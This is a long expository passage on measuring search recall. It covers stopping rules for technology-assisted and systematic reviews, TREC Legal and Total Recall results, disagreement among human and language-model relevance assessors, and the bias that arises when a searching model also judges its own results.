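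A formal check can miss the same articles as the search it is meant to test. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, a survey of the research on marine ecosystems, tested its search against 30 articles that the review team considered important. The team adjusted the search terms until the search found as many of these as was practical. The final search, across three databases, found 29 of the 30, which the team reported as "96.7% comprehensiveness". That figure measures how well the search found articles that the team already knew about and had tuned it to find. Articles from an unfamiliar field or with unfamiliar wording were less likely to be on the list and also less likely to be in the results, so recall over the whole literature could be much lower than 96.7%.

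### What user studies have measured

To test perceived recall directly, researchers can ask people what share of the relevant documents they think they found, then measure the actual share. The STAIRS study came close, since its lawyers had agreed on 75% recall as their standard. Most other user studies measured something else, usually satisfaction.

In the 1970s, William Cooper proposed judging a search by how satisfied its user was. Dagobert Soergel objected in *Is user satisfaction a hobgoblin?* (1976) that a search should be judged by whether it helps users do their task better, and that recall can be vital for some tasks even if it is unimportant or harmful for others. Soergel's measure suits tasks that need high recall better, as shown by the STAIRS lawyers, who were satisfied with incomplete searches.

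Hoenkamp and Van Vugt tested whether people would react to seeing a recall figure. They built an imitation of Google and gave 32 volunteers 24 tasks each. Some tasks called for one document, some for several and some for every relevant document. Each search returned ten results, sometimes beside a pie chart that supposedly showed the share of relevant documents the engine had found. The percentages were fake and ranged from 10% to 90%.

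Satisfaction and the wish to keep searching depended mostly on whether the results contained as many relevant documents as the task called for. When they did, satisfaction with the documents averaged 9.2 on an 11-point scale, and 29% of participants wanted to keep searching. When they did not, satisfaction averaged 4.2, and more than 80% wanted to continue. The chart had almost no effect overall. When the task called for every relevant document and the researchers considered it fulfilled, satisfaction was 9.9 with a high chart and 9.0 with a low one, but the chart did not change whether people wanted to continue.

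This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that showing an estimate of recall will stop people from quitting too early, but the setting was artificial. Most of the volunteers knew one of the researchers and had nothing at stake. The chart was new to them, and on many subjects ten results could not have satisfied a request for everything. A lawyer who saw "20%" beside a search that needed 75% might well react differently.

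Experiments on internet use and confidence lend only indirect support to the idea that people overestimate recall. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) reported nine experiments in which searching online for explanations led people to rate their own knowledge more highly. They concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding. The support is indirect because someone can overrate their own understanding and still suspect that a search missed most of what exists.

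Experience may not correct the error, because a search method can work well on one question and fail on the next. *Sensitivity and Predictive Value of 15 PubMed Search Strategies* (2012) compared ways of searching PubMed, the public gateway to MEDLINE, on 30 clinical questions for which systematic reviews had already identified the relevant articles. Even the best strategies found only about half of these articles on average, and their recall ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the question. Limiting the search to core medical journals reduced recall. The paper concludes that clinicians cannot foresee how successful a given search will be. A doctor who once checked a search against a systematic review and found it complete would therefore have learned little about whether the next search would be.

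## Deciding when to stop searching

People who search by hand tend to stop when they feel satisfied, and the STAIRS lawyers felt satisfied after finding a fifth of the relevant documents. Software that learns from a reviewer's judgments can estimate at any point how many relevant documents are still unread, which the lawyers could not do. Two exercises at TREC tested how good such estimates were and how well teams with this kind of software chose when to stop.

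### Systems that estimated their own recall

In 2010 the Legal Track gave eight teams a collection of 685,592 Enron emails and attachments. For each of eight requests, the teams received between a few hundred and about 1,850 documents already judged for relevance. Their software had to learn from these examples, rank the whole collection and estimate the probability that each document was relevant.

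Summing these probabilities gives an estimate of recall. If they sum to 600 for the top 20,000 documents and 1,000 for the whole collection, then an estimated 600 of the 1,000 relevant documents are in the top 20,000, a recall of 60%. The organisers had volunteers, mostly law students, judge a sample of documents, and used their judgments to measure the actual recall.

The teams submitted 20 sets of rankings, or runs. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track*, give the estimated and measured recall of each, averaged over the eight requests. For a reviewer who read only the top 20,000 documents, about 3% of the collection, 13 runs estimated recall too high and 7 too low. Some of the errors were enormous:

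| Team and run | Estimated recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| Democritus University of Thrace, first run | 86.5% | 29.9% |
| Democritus University of Thrace, second run | 69.5% | 29.9% |
| Democritus University of Thrace, third run | 43.0% | 29.9% |
| Backstop and Cleary Gottlieb | 8.0% | 42.5% |
| RMIT and Melbourne | 10.6% | 39.8% |
| Xerox | 51.7% | 49.8% |

The three Thrace runs had identical recall on every request, so they probably used the same ranking, yet the team's estimates differed by a factor of two. The measured figures are also uncertain because they come from samples, but no measurement error could make all three estimates right.

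Reading more documents did not make the estimates reliable. At 200,000 documents, about 30% of the collection, recall estimates were too high in 14 runs and too low in 6. In three runs from Ursinus College, the estimates were between 84% and 93% when actual recall was about 40%.

The organisers concluded that systems were "particularly poor" at helping users decide when to stop, with Xerox as a partial exception. The best Xerox run's recall estimates were within five points of its measured recall at all four depths the organisers checked. But these figures are averages over eight requests, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The organisers also scored each run at the cutoff based on its own probabilities, using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. On one request the Xerox run scored 3.8%, although a better cutoff in the same ranking would have scored 19.1%.

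### Declaring a reasonable result

By 2016 the test was closer to continuous active learning. In the Total Recall Track, teams submitted documents one at a time to a server, which immediately showed whether each was relevant. The main collection held 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's years as governor of Florida, and teams searched it for 34 topics. They also had to "call their shot" by marking when they would recommend stopping because more effort would be disproportionate.

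*TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, by Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, reports that the organisers' baseline program had a recall of about 95% at its declared stopping point. Automatic runs that built on it reached between 92% and 97%. Two commercial teams, whose staff searched and read documents themselves as well as using software, both had a recall of about 74% when they declared their searches complete. Automation alone did not explain the difference, because four automatic runs from another team, with much weaker rankings, had a recall of between 23% and 78% at their declared stopping points.

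The instructions asked the commercial teams for a reasonable result rather than a complete one, so the teams may not have believed they had found more than 74%. They also found 82% to 84% of the documents that assessors considered important. The automatic runs' high scores depended on immediate judgments from the same source that later scored them. The best fell to around 70% when a single different assessor decided what was relevant.

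The baseline program stopped based on a count of the documents it had submitted, without estimating its recall. This is one of several kinds of stopping rule now in use.

### Rules that count what reviewers have read

Lewis and colleagues classify stopping rules by whether they change the review and whether they give a statistical guarantee. An interventional rule changes how the software selects documents, for example by mixing in random ones. A standoff rule works with any method of selecting documents, and a hybrid rule combines an ordinary review with an interventional part. Any of these can be a heuristic rule, which relies on patterns that reviews usually follow, or a certification rule, which uses a random sample to provide the guarantee.

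The 2016 baseline used an effort-based heuristic that stopped the review once the number of irrelevant documents exceeded 1,000 plus half the number of relevant ones. A review that had found 100 relevant documents would stop after 1,051 irrelevant ones, and one that had found 2,000 would stop after 2,001. The allowance of 1,000 keeps a review from ending early because of a short run of irrelevant documents.

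The rule works only if the software ranks documents well. Suppose a collection contains 2,000 relevant documents, but only one in ten documents the software suggests is relevant. The review will stop after finding about 118 relevant documents and 1,062 irrelevant ones, a recall of 6%.

The "2399" rule stops a review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant document found. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, trace the number to the sample size that lawyers once used to estimate elusion (the share of unretrieved documents that are relevant) to within two percentage points. That sample size has no bearing on how much reading a particular search needs.

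Many scientists use an even simpler rule and stop after a certain number of irrelevant documents in a row. *When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 35,353 studies in which the reviewers had screened 2,908 when they reached 100 consecutive irrelevant ones and stopped. They later checked the reference lists of the studies they had included and found more relevant studies among those they had excluded unread.

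A more elaborate rule uses the knee, or bend, in the discovery curve, which plots the number of relevant documents found against the number read. The curve usually climbs steeply and then flattens. The rule divides the average rate of discovery before the bend by the rate after it. Suppose reviewers have read 3,000 documents and found 400 relevant ones, 380 of them in the first 1,000. The rate was 38 per hundred before the bend and about one per hundred after it. The rule adds one to the number of relevant documents found after the bend, making it 21, so the ratio is about 36.

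A review that has found at least 150 relevant documents may stop when the ratio reaches 6, provided that reviewers have read at least 1,000 documents. If the review has found fewer than 150, the required ratio is higher, because a few documents can easily bunch together by chance. It is 156 minus the number found, so a review with 50 relevant documents needs a ratio of 106.

A flat curve may only mean that the software has run out of documents like the ones it has learned to find. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (*Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, 2026) often saw curves go flat for a while and then climb again. They suspect that the software had reached a new cluster of relevant records. A lawyer whose software had learned to find documents that say "trap correction" would see the same flattening before the software found the first one that says "air truck".

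### Estimates from the software's predictions

Other heuristics use the idea behind the 2010 exercise and estimate how much relevant material is left to find. Quant, a rule proposed by Yang and colleagues, estimates recall by adding up the software's probabilities of relevance for the documents reviewers have read and dividing by the total for the whole collection. If the probabilities sum to 800 for the read documents and 200 for the unread ones, estimated recall is 80%. The rule uses probabilities even for documents whose relevance is already known, so that some of the software's errors affect both parts of the fraction and partly cancel.

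Quant depends on the probabilities being accurate. In tests on news articles, it tended to stop too late on easy subjects, where the software overestimated how many unread documents were relevant, and too early on hard ones. A variant called QuantCI calculates a confidence interval from the same probabilities and stops only when the interval's lower end reaches the target. With a 70% target, QuantCI cost on average 2.4 times as much as stopping at the ideal point, about the same as the knee rule.

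The interval can't correct for relevant documents that the model fails to recognize. If relevant documents use unfamiliar words, the software gives them low probabilities, so it ranks them near the bottom and leaves most of them out of its estimate of what remains.

Another approach fits a falling curve to the rate at which relevant documents have appeared and extends the curve over the unread ones. *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2023) combines such a curve with a classifier's predictions for the unread documents. With a target of 90% recall, its rule met the target on every topic in the Jeb Bush emails and averaged 99.9%, with only 2.8% of the collection read.

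On Enron email, however, the result depended on whether the classifier was adjusted for how rare relevant documents are. Without the adjustment, recall fell from 97% to 79% and the rule missed the 90% target every time. A user would have had no direct way to notice this without a collection in which every document had already been judged for relevance.

### Certifying recall with a random sample

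All these heuristics use judgments only of documents selected for reading. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no number of such judgments can guarantee a useful limit on what a search missed. Like the list of 25 results in the earlier example, they are consistent with any number of missed documents. Scanning the text of the unread documents gives the software more predictions but no judgments to check them against. To learn how much the search missed, somebody has to judge a sample of the documents it would leave out.

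Reviewers can draw the sample before the review starts. Under Cormack and Grossman's Target rule, they read random documents until they have found 10 relevant ones. They keep these hidden from the software, run the review as usual and stop when the review has found all 10. If the review had found only 70% of the relevant documents, the chance that it had found all 10 would be 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. Finding all 10 therefore supports a claim of at least 70% recall with 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues calculate that it supports a claim of at least 74%.

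Their own rule, QBCB, works with other targets and doesn't require the review to find every hidden document. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, the requirements are:

| Relevant documents in the random sample | Number the review must find before stopping |
|---|---|
| 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 28 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 158 | 135 |
| 457 | 380 |

A small sample can lead to more work than it saves. With 14 hidden documents, one that is hard to find, or that a reviewer wrongly marked as relevant, can force people to read almost the entire collection. In one simulated search, the worst of 100 trials took 14 times as much effort with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30. But finding 30 relevant documents at random means reading about 3,000 if only 1% are relevant.

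### Testing until a sample passes

A random sample loses some of its value if reviewers keep checking it and stop as soon as the result looks good. Suppose they have hidden a random sample of 10 relevant documents and want 80% recall. If they stop when the review finds the eighth, average recall will be only 73%, because the 10 documents divide the sequence of relevant documents into 11 stretches of equal average length, which puts the eighth document on average 8/11 of the way through. About 68% of such reviews would stop before reaching 80% recall, according to a binomial calculation, although the estimate would be exactly 80% in every one.

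The estimate rises only when the review finds a hidden document, and the rule stops the review as soon as the estimate reaches the target. Sometimes the review finds that document early by luck, when recall is still below the target. Lewis and colleagues derive the same bias for a target of 50%, where a sample of 10 hidden documents gives an average recall of about 45%. Larger samples reduce the bias. With 50 hidden documents and a target of 80%, average recall would be 78%, but 58% of reviews would still stop below the target.

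Drawing a new sample for each test doesn't remove the problem. Lewis and colleagues describe a common practice in which a team reviews documents until the review seems finished, then samples the unread ones. If the sample fails the test, the team adds it to the training data, continues the review and tests again later. In one version, the team stops only when a sample contains no relevant documents. In another, it stops when estimated recall is high enough.

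Suppose a collection has 500 relevant documents. The team first tests whether to stop when it has found 250 of them, and tests again after every 25 more. Each time, it judges a new random sample of 400 from about 10,000 unread documents and stops if estimated recall is at least 80%. The table shows how often this rule would end the review too soon.

| True recall at the test | Chance that this test passes | Chance that the review has stopped by now |
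|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 55% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 4% | 5% |
| 65% | 8% | 12% |
| 70% | 15% | 25% |
| 75% | 26% | 44% |

If reviewers kept testing samples until one passed, 44% of reviews would stop before reaching 80% recall, even though no single test has more than a 26% chance of passing wrongly. The report would show only the sample that passed, with an estimated recall of 80% or more. A reader who did not know about the failed tests would trust the report too much.

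Lewis and colleagues' simplest remedy, QPET, requires finding at most one more hidden document before stopping. In the example with 10 hidden documents, it would stop at the ninth, with an average recall of 82%. That corrects the average, but about 38% of reviews would still fall short of 80%. QBCB gives confidence in each individual review because it sets the required number of finds in advance, with a margin for chance.

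Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend finalizing the search and the test before anyone looks at the judgments in the test sample. The team can still use other judgments to improve the search. If the team expects to widen the search in stages, it can specify all the stages in advance and certify them with one shared sample. A team that wants the option of testing five times can also allow each test a 1% risk of a wrong pass instead of 5%, which keeps the total risk within 5%. An overseer should always ask how many tests the team ran, including the ones that failed.

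### Stopping a systematic review

Systematic reviewers have the same problem when they screen thousands of abstracts from a database search. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, proposed a test for when to stop. Software ranks the abstracts, and reviewers screen them in that order. At some point they switch to screening the remaining abstracts at random.

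After reviewers screen each random abstract, the test supposes that recall is still below the target and calculates the smallest number of relevant abstracts that could have remained when random screening began. It then calculates the probability that reviewers would find as few relevant abstracts as they did if that many had remained, using the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws from a limited pile without putting anything back. If the probability is below 5%, the reviewers can stop and report 95% confidence that they reached the target.

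How much extra screening is needed depends heavily on how many relevant studies there are. In one test collection, reviewers had found 45 of 47 relevant studies and had 5,029 abstracts left. With a target of 95%, they had to rule out three or more relevant studies among the remaining abstracts. They would need to screen about 3,200 of these at random to do that, if none turned out to be relevant. In another collection, they had to rule out 13 or more among 3,369, which would take only about 700.

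Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also tried a version without random screening. It treats the latest abstracts in the ranking as if they were a random sample. This should be cautious as long as the software's choices are at least as likely to be relevant as random ones. They simulated both versions on 21 completed reviews, 100 times each, and compared them with two common heuristics:

| Rule, with a 95% recall target | Simulations that missed the target | Average share of screening saved |
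|---|---|---|
| Test with random screening | 3.3% | 15% |
| Test on the ranked abstracts | 1.0% | 17% |
| Stop after 50 irrelevant abstracts in a row | 39% | 41% |
| Stop at the number of relevant studies predicted from an initial sample | 40% | Most often 0% |

Stopping after 50 irrelevant abstracts saves the most work, partly because it often ends screening too soon. Reviewers also stop early if the estimate from the initial sample in the last row is too low. If the estimate is too high, they never find that many relevant studies and have to screen everything.

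Reviewers repeat the test after every abstract, and Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not formally correct for this repetition. They simulated six scenarios, drawing a million random samples in each. When recall started below the target, the test stopped too early in very close to 5% of samples. The repetition therefore seems to have little effect in practice, though simulations can't prove that this holds for every collection.

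### Stopping rules compared in 2026

The largest recent comparison supports the statistical approach. Repke and colleagues ran 15 stopping methods on 81 sets of records that people had screened in full, mostly for systematic reviews. The table below shows results for some of these methods, with a 95% target for those that accept one. The last column gives the range of results excluding the lowest and highest tenth.

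| Method | Simulations that missed the target | Average recall | Range of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test | 0% | 100% | 99–100% |
| QBCB | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| QuantCI | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Prediction from an initial random sample | 51% | 89% | 70–100% |
| Curve based on a point process | 60% | 53% | 2–100% |
| 2399 rule | No target | 99% | 96–100% |
| Knee | No target | 90% | 36–100% |
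| Fixed number of irrelevant records in a row | No target | 34% | 0–100% |

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test was the only one of the 15 compared that never missed a target at any level. Müller-Hansen is also one of the comparison's eight authors, and they disclose this. QBCB and QuantCI occasionally missed a lower target of 80%. The 2399 rule did well partly because 37 of the collections held fewer than 2,399 records, so in those it never stopped before the end.

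Stopping reliably required a lot of extra reading. With a 95% target, reviewers using the Callaghan and Müller-Hansen test screened on average 34% of the records that remained after they had reached the target. The figure was 48% for QuantCI and 52% for QBCB, not counting the work of finding the hidden sample.

Heuristics did poorly partly because Repke and colleagues tried a wide range of settings. A well-chosen number of consecutive irrelevant records would do better than the 34% average, but Repke and colleagues found no dependable way to choose that number in advance. Kempny and colleagues had the same difficulty in 35,000 simulations with ASReview, a popular open-source screening tool. To avoid missing any relevant study, reviewers would have had to keep going through a run of irrelevant records averaging 2% of one collection and 31% of another. The average share they had to screen to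 find everything ranged from 2.9% to 76.9%, so stopping after a fixed percentage would not work either.

A stopping method can succeed in one test and do poorly in another, as the point-process method did. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson's version met nearly all its targets, with or without the classifier, while the version that Repke and colleagues tested missed most of its targets. The two teams used different rankings, collections and software, so a new user can't predict from either result how well the method will work.

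These comparisons provide little evidence about language models as reviewers. Repke and colleagues ranked records with conventional classifiers and smaller transformer models, and described ranking with large language models as ongoing research. A language model may rank records better, which would save work under any of these rules. Like the self-estimates of 2010, its own estimate of how much it has found would still need testing against judged samples. If the model also judges the random sample, its mistakes will affect the certificate.

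Many published reviews do not let readers check which stopping rule the reviewers used. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software excluded some records without a person reading them, and 57 did not state a stopping rule. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* reports that most ready-to-use tools do not include one, which may be part of the reason. The tool described in *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) offers both Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test and a count of consecutive irrelevant records, so readers who know the tool still need to know which rule the reviewers chose.

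### Stopping when the question is settled

Some researchers have recently asked whether reviewers need a recall target at all. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes weighing the cost of more screening against its value for the decision the review will inform. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, tested a related idea on reviews of medical tests. Their rule combines the results of the studies found so far. If the question is whether a test detects more than 75% of cases, screening stops when the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate lies entirely above or below 75%.

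Across 135 questions of this kind, the rule saved 74% of the screening and found only 42% of the relevant studies, but its answer matched the answer from the full set of studies in 93% of cases. A version of the knee rule did better on all three measures, saving slightly more screening, finding 91% of the studies and matching the full set's answer in 98% of cases. On a second set of questions, about false alarms, the new rule saved more screening than the knee rule (85% against 75%) and matched the full set's answer almost as often (97% of cases against 99%).

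This approach suits questions with a numerical answer to which each study adds a little. It assumes that the studies found first resemble the ones still unread. If studies with unfavourable results use different wording and rank lower, the interval may settle on the wrong side of the threshold. The rule does not help when the claim is that no study has reported a particular side effect, because supporting that claim still requires high recall.

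## Choosing who judges relevance

Every recall figure depends on an assessor, either a person or a model, who decides which returned documents count as found and which discarded ones count as missed. Statistical stopping rules such as QBCB assume those decisions are correct, but an equally competent assessor could judge the same search and arrive at a very different recall.

### How often assessors disagree

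A common measure of agreement between assessors is overlap, the number of documents both call relevant divided by the number at least one calls relevant. If two assessors each mark 100 documents relevant and have 65 in common, the overlap is 65 out of 135, or 48%.

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, studied TREC topics for which two more assessors had rejudged some of the first assessor's documents. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, put the overlap in that study at around 40%. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, quote and then dispute Voorhees's conclusion that 65% recall at 65% precision is a "practical upper bound on retrieval performance". Either assessor in the example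 would get that score if judged against the other.

Agreement can be much lower in legal work. When Verizon bought MCI, 225 lawyers spent four months reading 1.6 million documents for the Justice Department. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, had two teams of experienced reviewers judge a random sample of 5,000 of these documents again, without seeing the original decisions. The lawyers had marked 488 of the sample as relevant. Team A confirmed 49% of those and Team B confirmed 54%, and each team also marked as relevant about a thousand documents that the lawyers had rejected.

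The teams agreed with the lawyers on 76% and 72% of all documents, but a reviewer who rejected everything would have agreed on 90%. The overlap was only 16%. By Team A's judgments, the original review found 238 of 1,209 relevant documents, a recall of 20%. That is as low as in the STAIRS study, even though lawyers had read every document in this one. A senior Verizon litigator who co-wrote the study then settled the disagreements between the two teams, but by the settled judgments the original recall was still only 23%.

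Even one expert is inconsistent over time. Roger Christman, a Virginia state archivist, classified 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration and, more than two years later, rejudged a sample of 2,798 without seeing his earlier decisions. Cormack and Grossman (2026) report in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that his two sets of judgments overlapped by 60% to 81%, depending on the category. At 60%, if he marked the same number of documents relevant both times, his earlier judgments would have a recall of about 75% when measured against his later ones.

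Assessors disagree partly because they get tired and make slips, but much of the disagreement comes from reading the query differently. Parry and colleagues asked assessors to write down what they thought each query was for. One query was about the types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, that cerebral palsy causes. One assessor imagined somebody trying to understand a sibling's future, while the other imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms, and rejected nearly everything.

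Reviewers can also diverge during a review. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe four barristers who reviewed documents for an Irish lawsuit using continuous active learning. By the 39th batch, one had finished, another was marking 15% of documents relevant, a third was marking 3%, and the fourth was still marking 97%. A team that stops when relevant documents run out would stop at very different points depending on which barrister's judgments it used.

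More briefing and checking did not eliminate disagreement. Pairs of barristers who had received the same briefing agreed on 56% to 97% of the documents they both reviewed. The solicitors who checked their work knew the case well, but they agreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers agreed with each other.

### One search scored by five standards

The organisers of TREC 2016 measured how recall changes with the assessor. For each of the 34 topics in the Jeb Bush emails, three additional assessors independently judged a sample of 50 documents. Grossman and colleagues then recalculated each run's recall at its declared stopping point, first using each assessor's judgments separately and then using the majority view. The table shows the results for three of the runs.

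| Judgments used | Organisers' baseline | Best automatic run | Commercial team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 94.5% | 97.1% | 73.6% |
| Majority of three assessors | 88.3% | 91.2% | 74.2% |
| First assessor | 73.3% | 73.7% | 60.4% |
| Second assessor | 71.7% | 72.6% | 57.9% |
| Third assessor | 69.9% | 73.5% | 58.7% |

The automatic runs lost more than 20 points when a single new assessor scored them. Grossman and colleagues blame documents that the assessor wrongly marked relevant. If 30% of the documents an assessor marks relevant are mistakes, a perfect search will leave them out and score only 70% recall. A majority vote removes many one-off mistakes. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) estimate that one expert scored by a second would reach about 65% recall and precision, while the majority view of three experts would reach about 75% on both.

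The three runs rank in the same order in all five rows. Voorhees likewise found that changing assessors altered the ranking of search systems very little. Comparing two searches by the same judgments is therefore much safer than relying on the recall of one. A person with a single set of results usually has only one recall figure, and needs to know who judged relevance before deciding whether 70% is poor or about as good as people can do.

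### Small errors in a large discard pile

An assessor's mistakes matter most when relevant documents are rare. Suppose a search finds 80 relevant documents and discards 10,000 documents, 20 of which are relevant, so its recall is 80%. An assessor then reads all the discarded documents.

| Assessor's mistakes | Apparent misses | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80% |
| Accepts 1% of the irrelevant documents | 120 | 40% |
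| Overlooks half the relevant documents | 10 | 89% |
| Both | 110 | 42% |

The assessor in the second row correctly rejects 99% of the irrelevant documents, but there are 9,980 of them, so the remaining 1% adds about 100 false misses. Even an error rate of 0.2% would double the number of misses and cut apparent recall to 67%. Overlooking relevant documents has a smaller effect here because there are only 20 of them, but it makes a poor search look better.

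A larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. Rechecking the documents marked relevant is more useful, since 100 of the 120 in the second row are mistakes. At TREC 2009, rechecking just three documents cast doubt on a recall figure of 2%. But rechecking only documents marked relevant can only raise the recall estimate, so the second assessor should also receive some marked irrelevant, mixed in without labels.

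### A team that corrected the answers

The commercial team in the TREC 2016 table was the e-Discovery Team, led by a practising lawyer. It reported average recall of 91.57% by its own corrected judgments and 75.46% by the official ones. The second figure is slightly above the organisers' figure of 73.6%.

The team made the corrections because its lawyers thought the official judgments contained errors on most topics. For each topic, a lawyer read every email that TREC had marked relevant and every one that TREC had unexpectedly marked irrelevant, some of them several times. The lawyers deferred somewhat to the official assessors but did not feel bound by their judgments. They criticised academic teams for accepting the official answers on faith.

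On one topic, a trademark dispute involving Bacardi, the team submitted the 38 documents it considered relevant. The official assessors accepted 33 of these and judged five documents relevant that the team had not submitted. The team's recall was therefore 87% by the official judgments and 100% by its own. The lawyer on that topic specialised in trademark law and may well have been right about some of the ten disputed documents.

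The organisers replied in Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*. They calculated an average overlap of 75% between the corrected and official judgments, which is higher than independent experts usually reach. The disagreement was therefore not evidence that the official judgments were unusually bad. The organisers did not decide which set was more correct.

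The organisers also scored their automatic baseline by the team's corrected judgments. When both were allowed to read the same number of documents, the baseline reached 74% recall and the team 73%. The baseline reached 79% when it also learned from the corrected judgments. The organisers had an interest in their baseline, but they were using the team's preferred standard. The corrections raised the team's reported recall but did not show that the team had searched better than the software.

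The lawyers also reread the documents knowing what they had submitted and how TREC had ruled, so it is hard to tell how much of the 16-point rise came from fixing errors and how much from siding with their own earlier decisions. Lawyers without that knowledge could have settled the disputes more convincingly.

### Blind assessment

In a blind assessment, the assessor judges a document without knowing whether the search found or rejected it. Grossman and Cormack compare assessors who know the earlier decisions with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people who knew the answers. They argue that nobody can put a limit on the error this knowledge causes.

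Using a different assessor does not make the assessment blind. Harbison and colleagues tested a leading commercial TAR tool by sampling its discard pile, once with the barristers who had done the review and once with a different pair. They also ran a broader test that included documents found by the tool, documents found by a rival tool and documents that reviewers had mislabelled. Across the six categories with all three figures, recall averaged 70% with the original barristers, 69% with the new pair and 57% in the broader test.

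Reviewers judging a sample of the discard pile know that the search rejected every document in it, and that marking few of them relevant will make the review look better. Harbison and colleagues think this leads reviewers, consciously or not, to apply a stricter standard than they did during the review. The new pair's results also varied widely, lowering recall from 89% to 15% on one category and raising it from 67% to 93% on another. Grossman and Cormack, who co-wrote the paper, had developed the rival tool, so they were not neutral about the commercial one.

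In a blind test, reviewers judge the relevance of discarded documents mixed with ones the search found, with no sign of where each came from. Some courts have ordered such tests. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) propose two designs that build blind judgments into the review itself. Both compare the recall of technology-assisted review with the recall lawyers would have reached by reading the whole collection. They are meant to avoid a common circularity in which the same decisions train the software, determine when it stops and measure how well it did.

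In a simple version of the comparison, one reviewer judges a random sample of the collection, and a second assessor judges the same documents without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. Suppose the second assessor marks 100 documents relevant, and the first reviewer had marked 65 of them. An exhaustive review by people like the first reviewer would then have a recall of about 65%. If the TAR review found 62 of the same 100, its recall is 62%. Reading everything would have gained only about three points, although 62% looks like a serious failure on its own.

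Comparing a machine search with human reviewers is a fair test of whether a party should have paid lawyers to read everything. It is a weaker test of a claim that no report of a side effect exists, because a search can match human reviewers and still miss a third of what another expert would call relevant.

### Language models as assessors

Software could match a second human reviewer even before language models. In the Verizon study, two commercial systems agreed with the original lawyers on about 83% of documents, while the human teams agreed with them on 72% and 76%. A 2026 dispute over a generative AI tool shows how much the choice of assessor still affects such comparisons.

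The law firm Redgrave tested an AI tool on 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation, using one expert's judgments of a random 1,000 as the standard. It reported recall of 88% for the AI tool and 64% for an older technology-assisted review (TAR) process. Cormack and Grossman object in their 2026 paper that a document counted as found by the older process only if contract lawyers also marked it relevant, while the AI tool's results had no such filter. When the filter was applied to both, recall was 59.5% for the AI tool and 64% for the older process. Without it, recall was 88% and 97%. Removing the filter raised recall by about 30 points for each tool, while the difference between the tools was less than 10 points either way.

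The AI tool agreed with the expert about as much as the contract lawyers did. The lawyers' overlap with the expert was 32%, while the tool's was 28% on a broad setting that included marginal documents and 42% on a strict one.

Using the tool's broad setting to judge relevance would still give low recall scores. The expert marked 73 of the 1,000 documents relevant, while the reported figures imply that the tool marked about 224, including 64 of the expert's 73. A search that found exactly the expert's 73 documents would have a recall of 29% (64 out of 224) by the tool's judgments and about 39% by the contract lawyers' judgments.

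These results come from one lawsuit, one expert and prompts that Redgrave has kept confidential. The opioid litigation was also heavily publicised, so the tool may do worse on an obscure case. Cormack and Grossman, who developed competing methods, acknowledge the narrow evidence and the publicity.

### When the searcher and the assessor are related

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) describes evaluation as treating some uncertain judgments as certainly true. If the model that did the searching also makes those judgments, its mistakes become part of the standard.

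Suppose a collection has 100 relevant documents, and a model finds 60 but misses the other 40 because they use unfamiliar terms. If the same model then judges the discarded documents, it may reject all 40 again, giving an estimated recall of 100%. A related model that identifies 10 of them would give an estimate of 60 out of 70, or 86%. An unrelated assessor who identifies 26 would give an estimate of 70%, which is still too high but much closer to the true 60%.

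Cormack and Grossman argue in their 2017 paper that when recall is nearly perfect, a test largely measures how well a method reproduces the flaws in the relevance judgments. A method with similar flaws can reproduce systematic errors in the judgments, but no method can reproduce random ones. Asking the same model twice, or taking a majority vote of its answers, therefore does little to correct errors it makes consistently.

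Parry and colleagues provide indirect evidence that search systems can become tuned to particular assessors. Eight retrieval researchers rejudged results for 43 web queries from a 2019 test that developers had used heavily since. The overall ranking of systems changed little, but systems that used large language models, or had learned from their output, moved the most and often fell. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the original judgments had fitted some systems to the original assessors' preferences.

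Neither this experiment nor the opioid study had a related model judge the searching model's results, so the size of the bias is unknown. Models with different names may also be related, since developers often train smaller models on the output of larger ones. People can look for shared errors by judging a sample of the documents that both models rejected, mixed with some that both accepted, without seeing either model's verdicts.

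## Estimating from a sample what was missed

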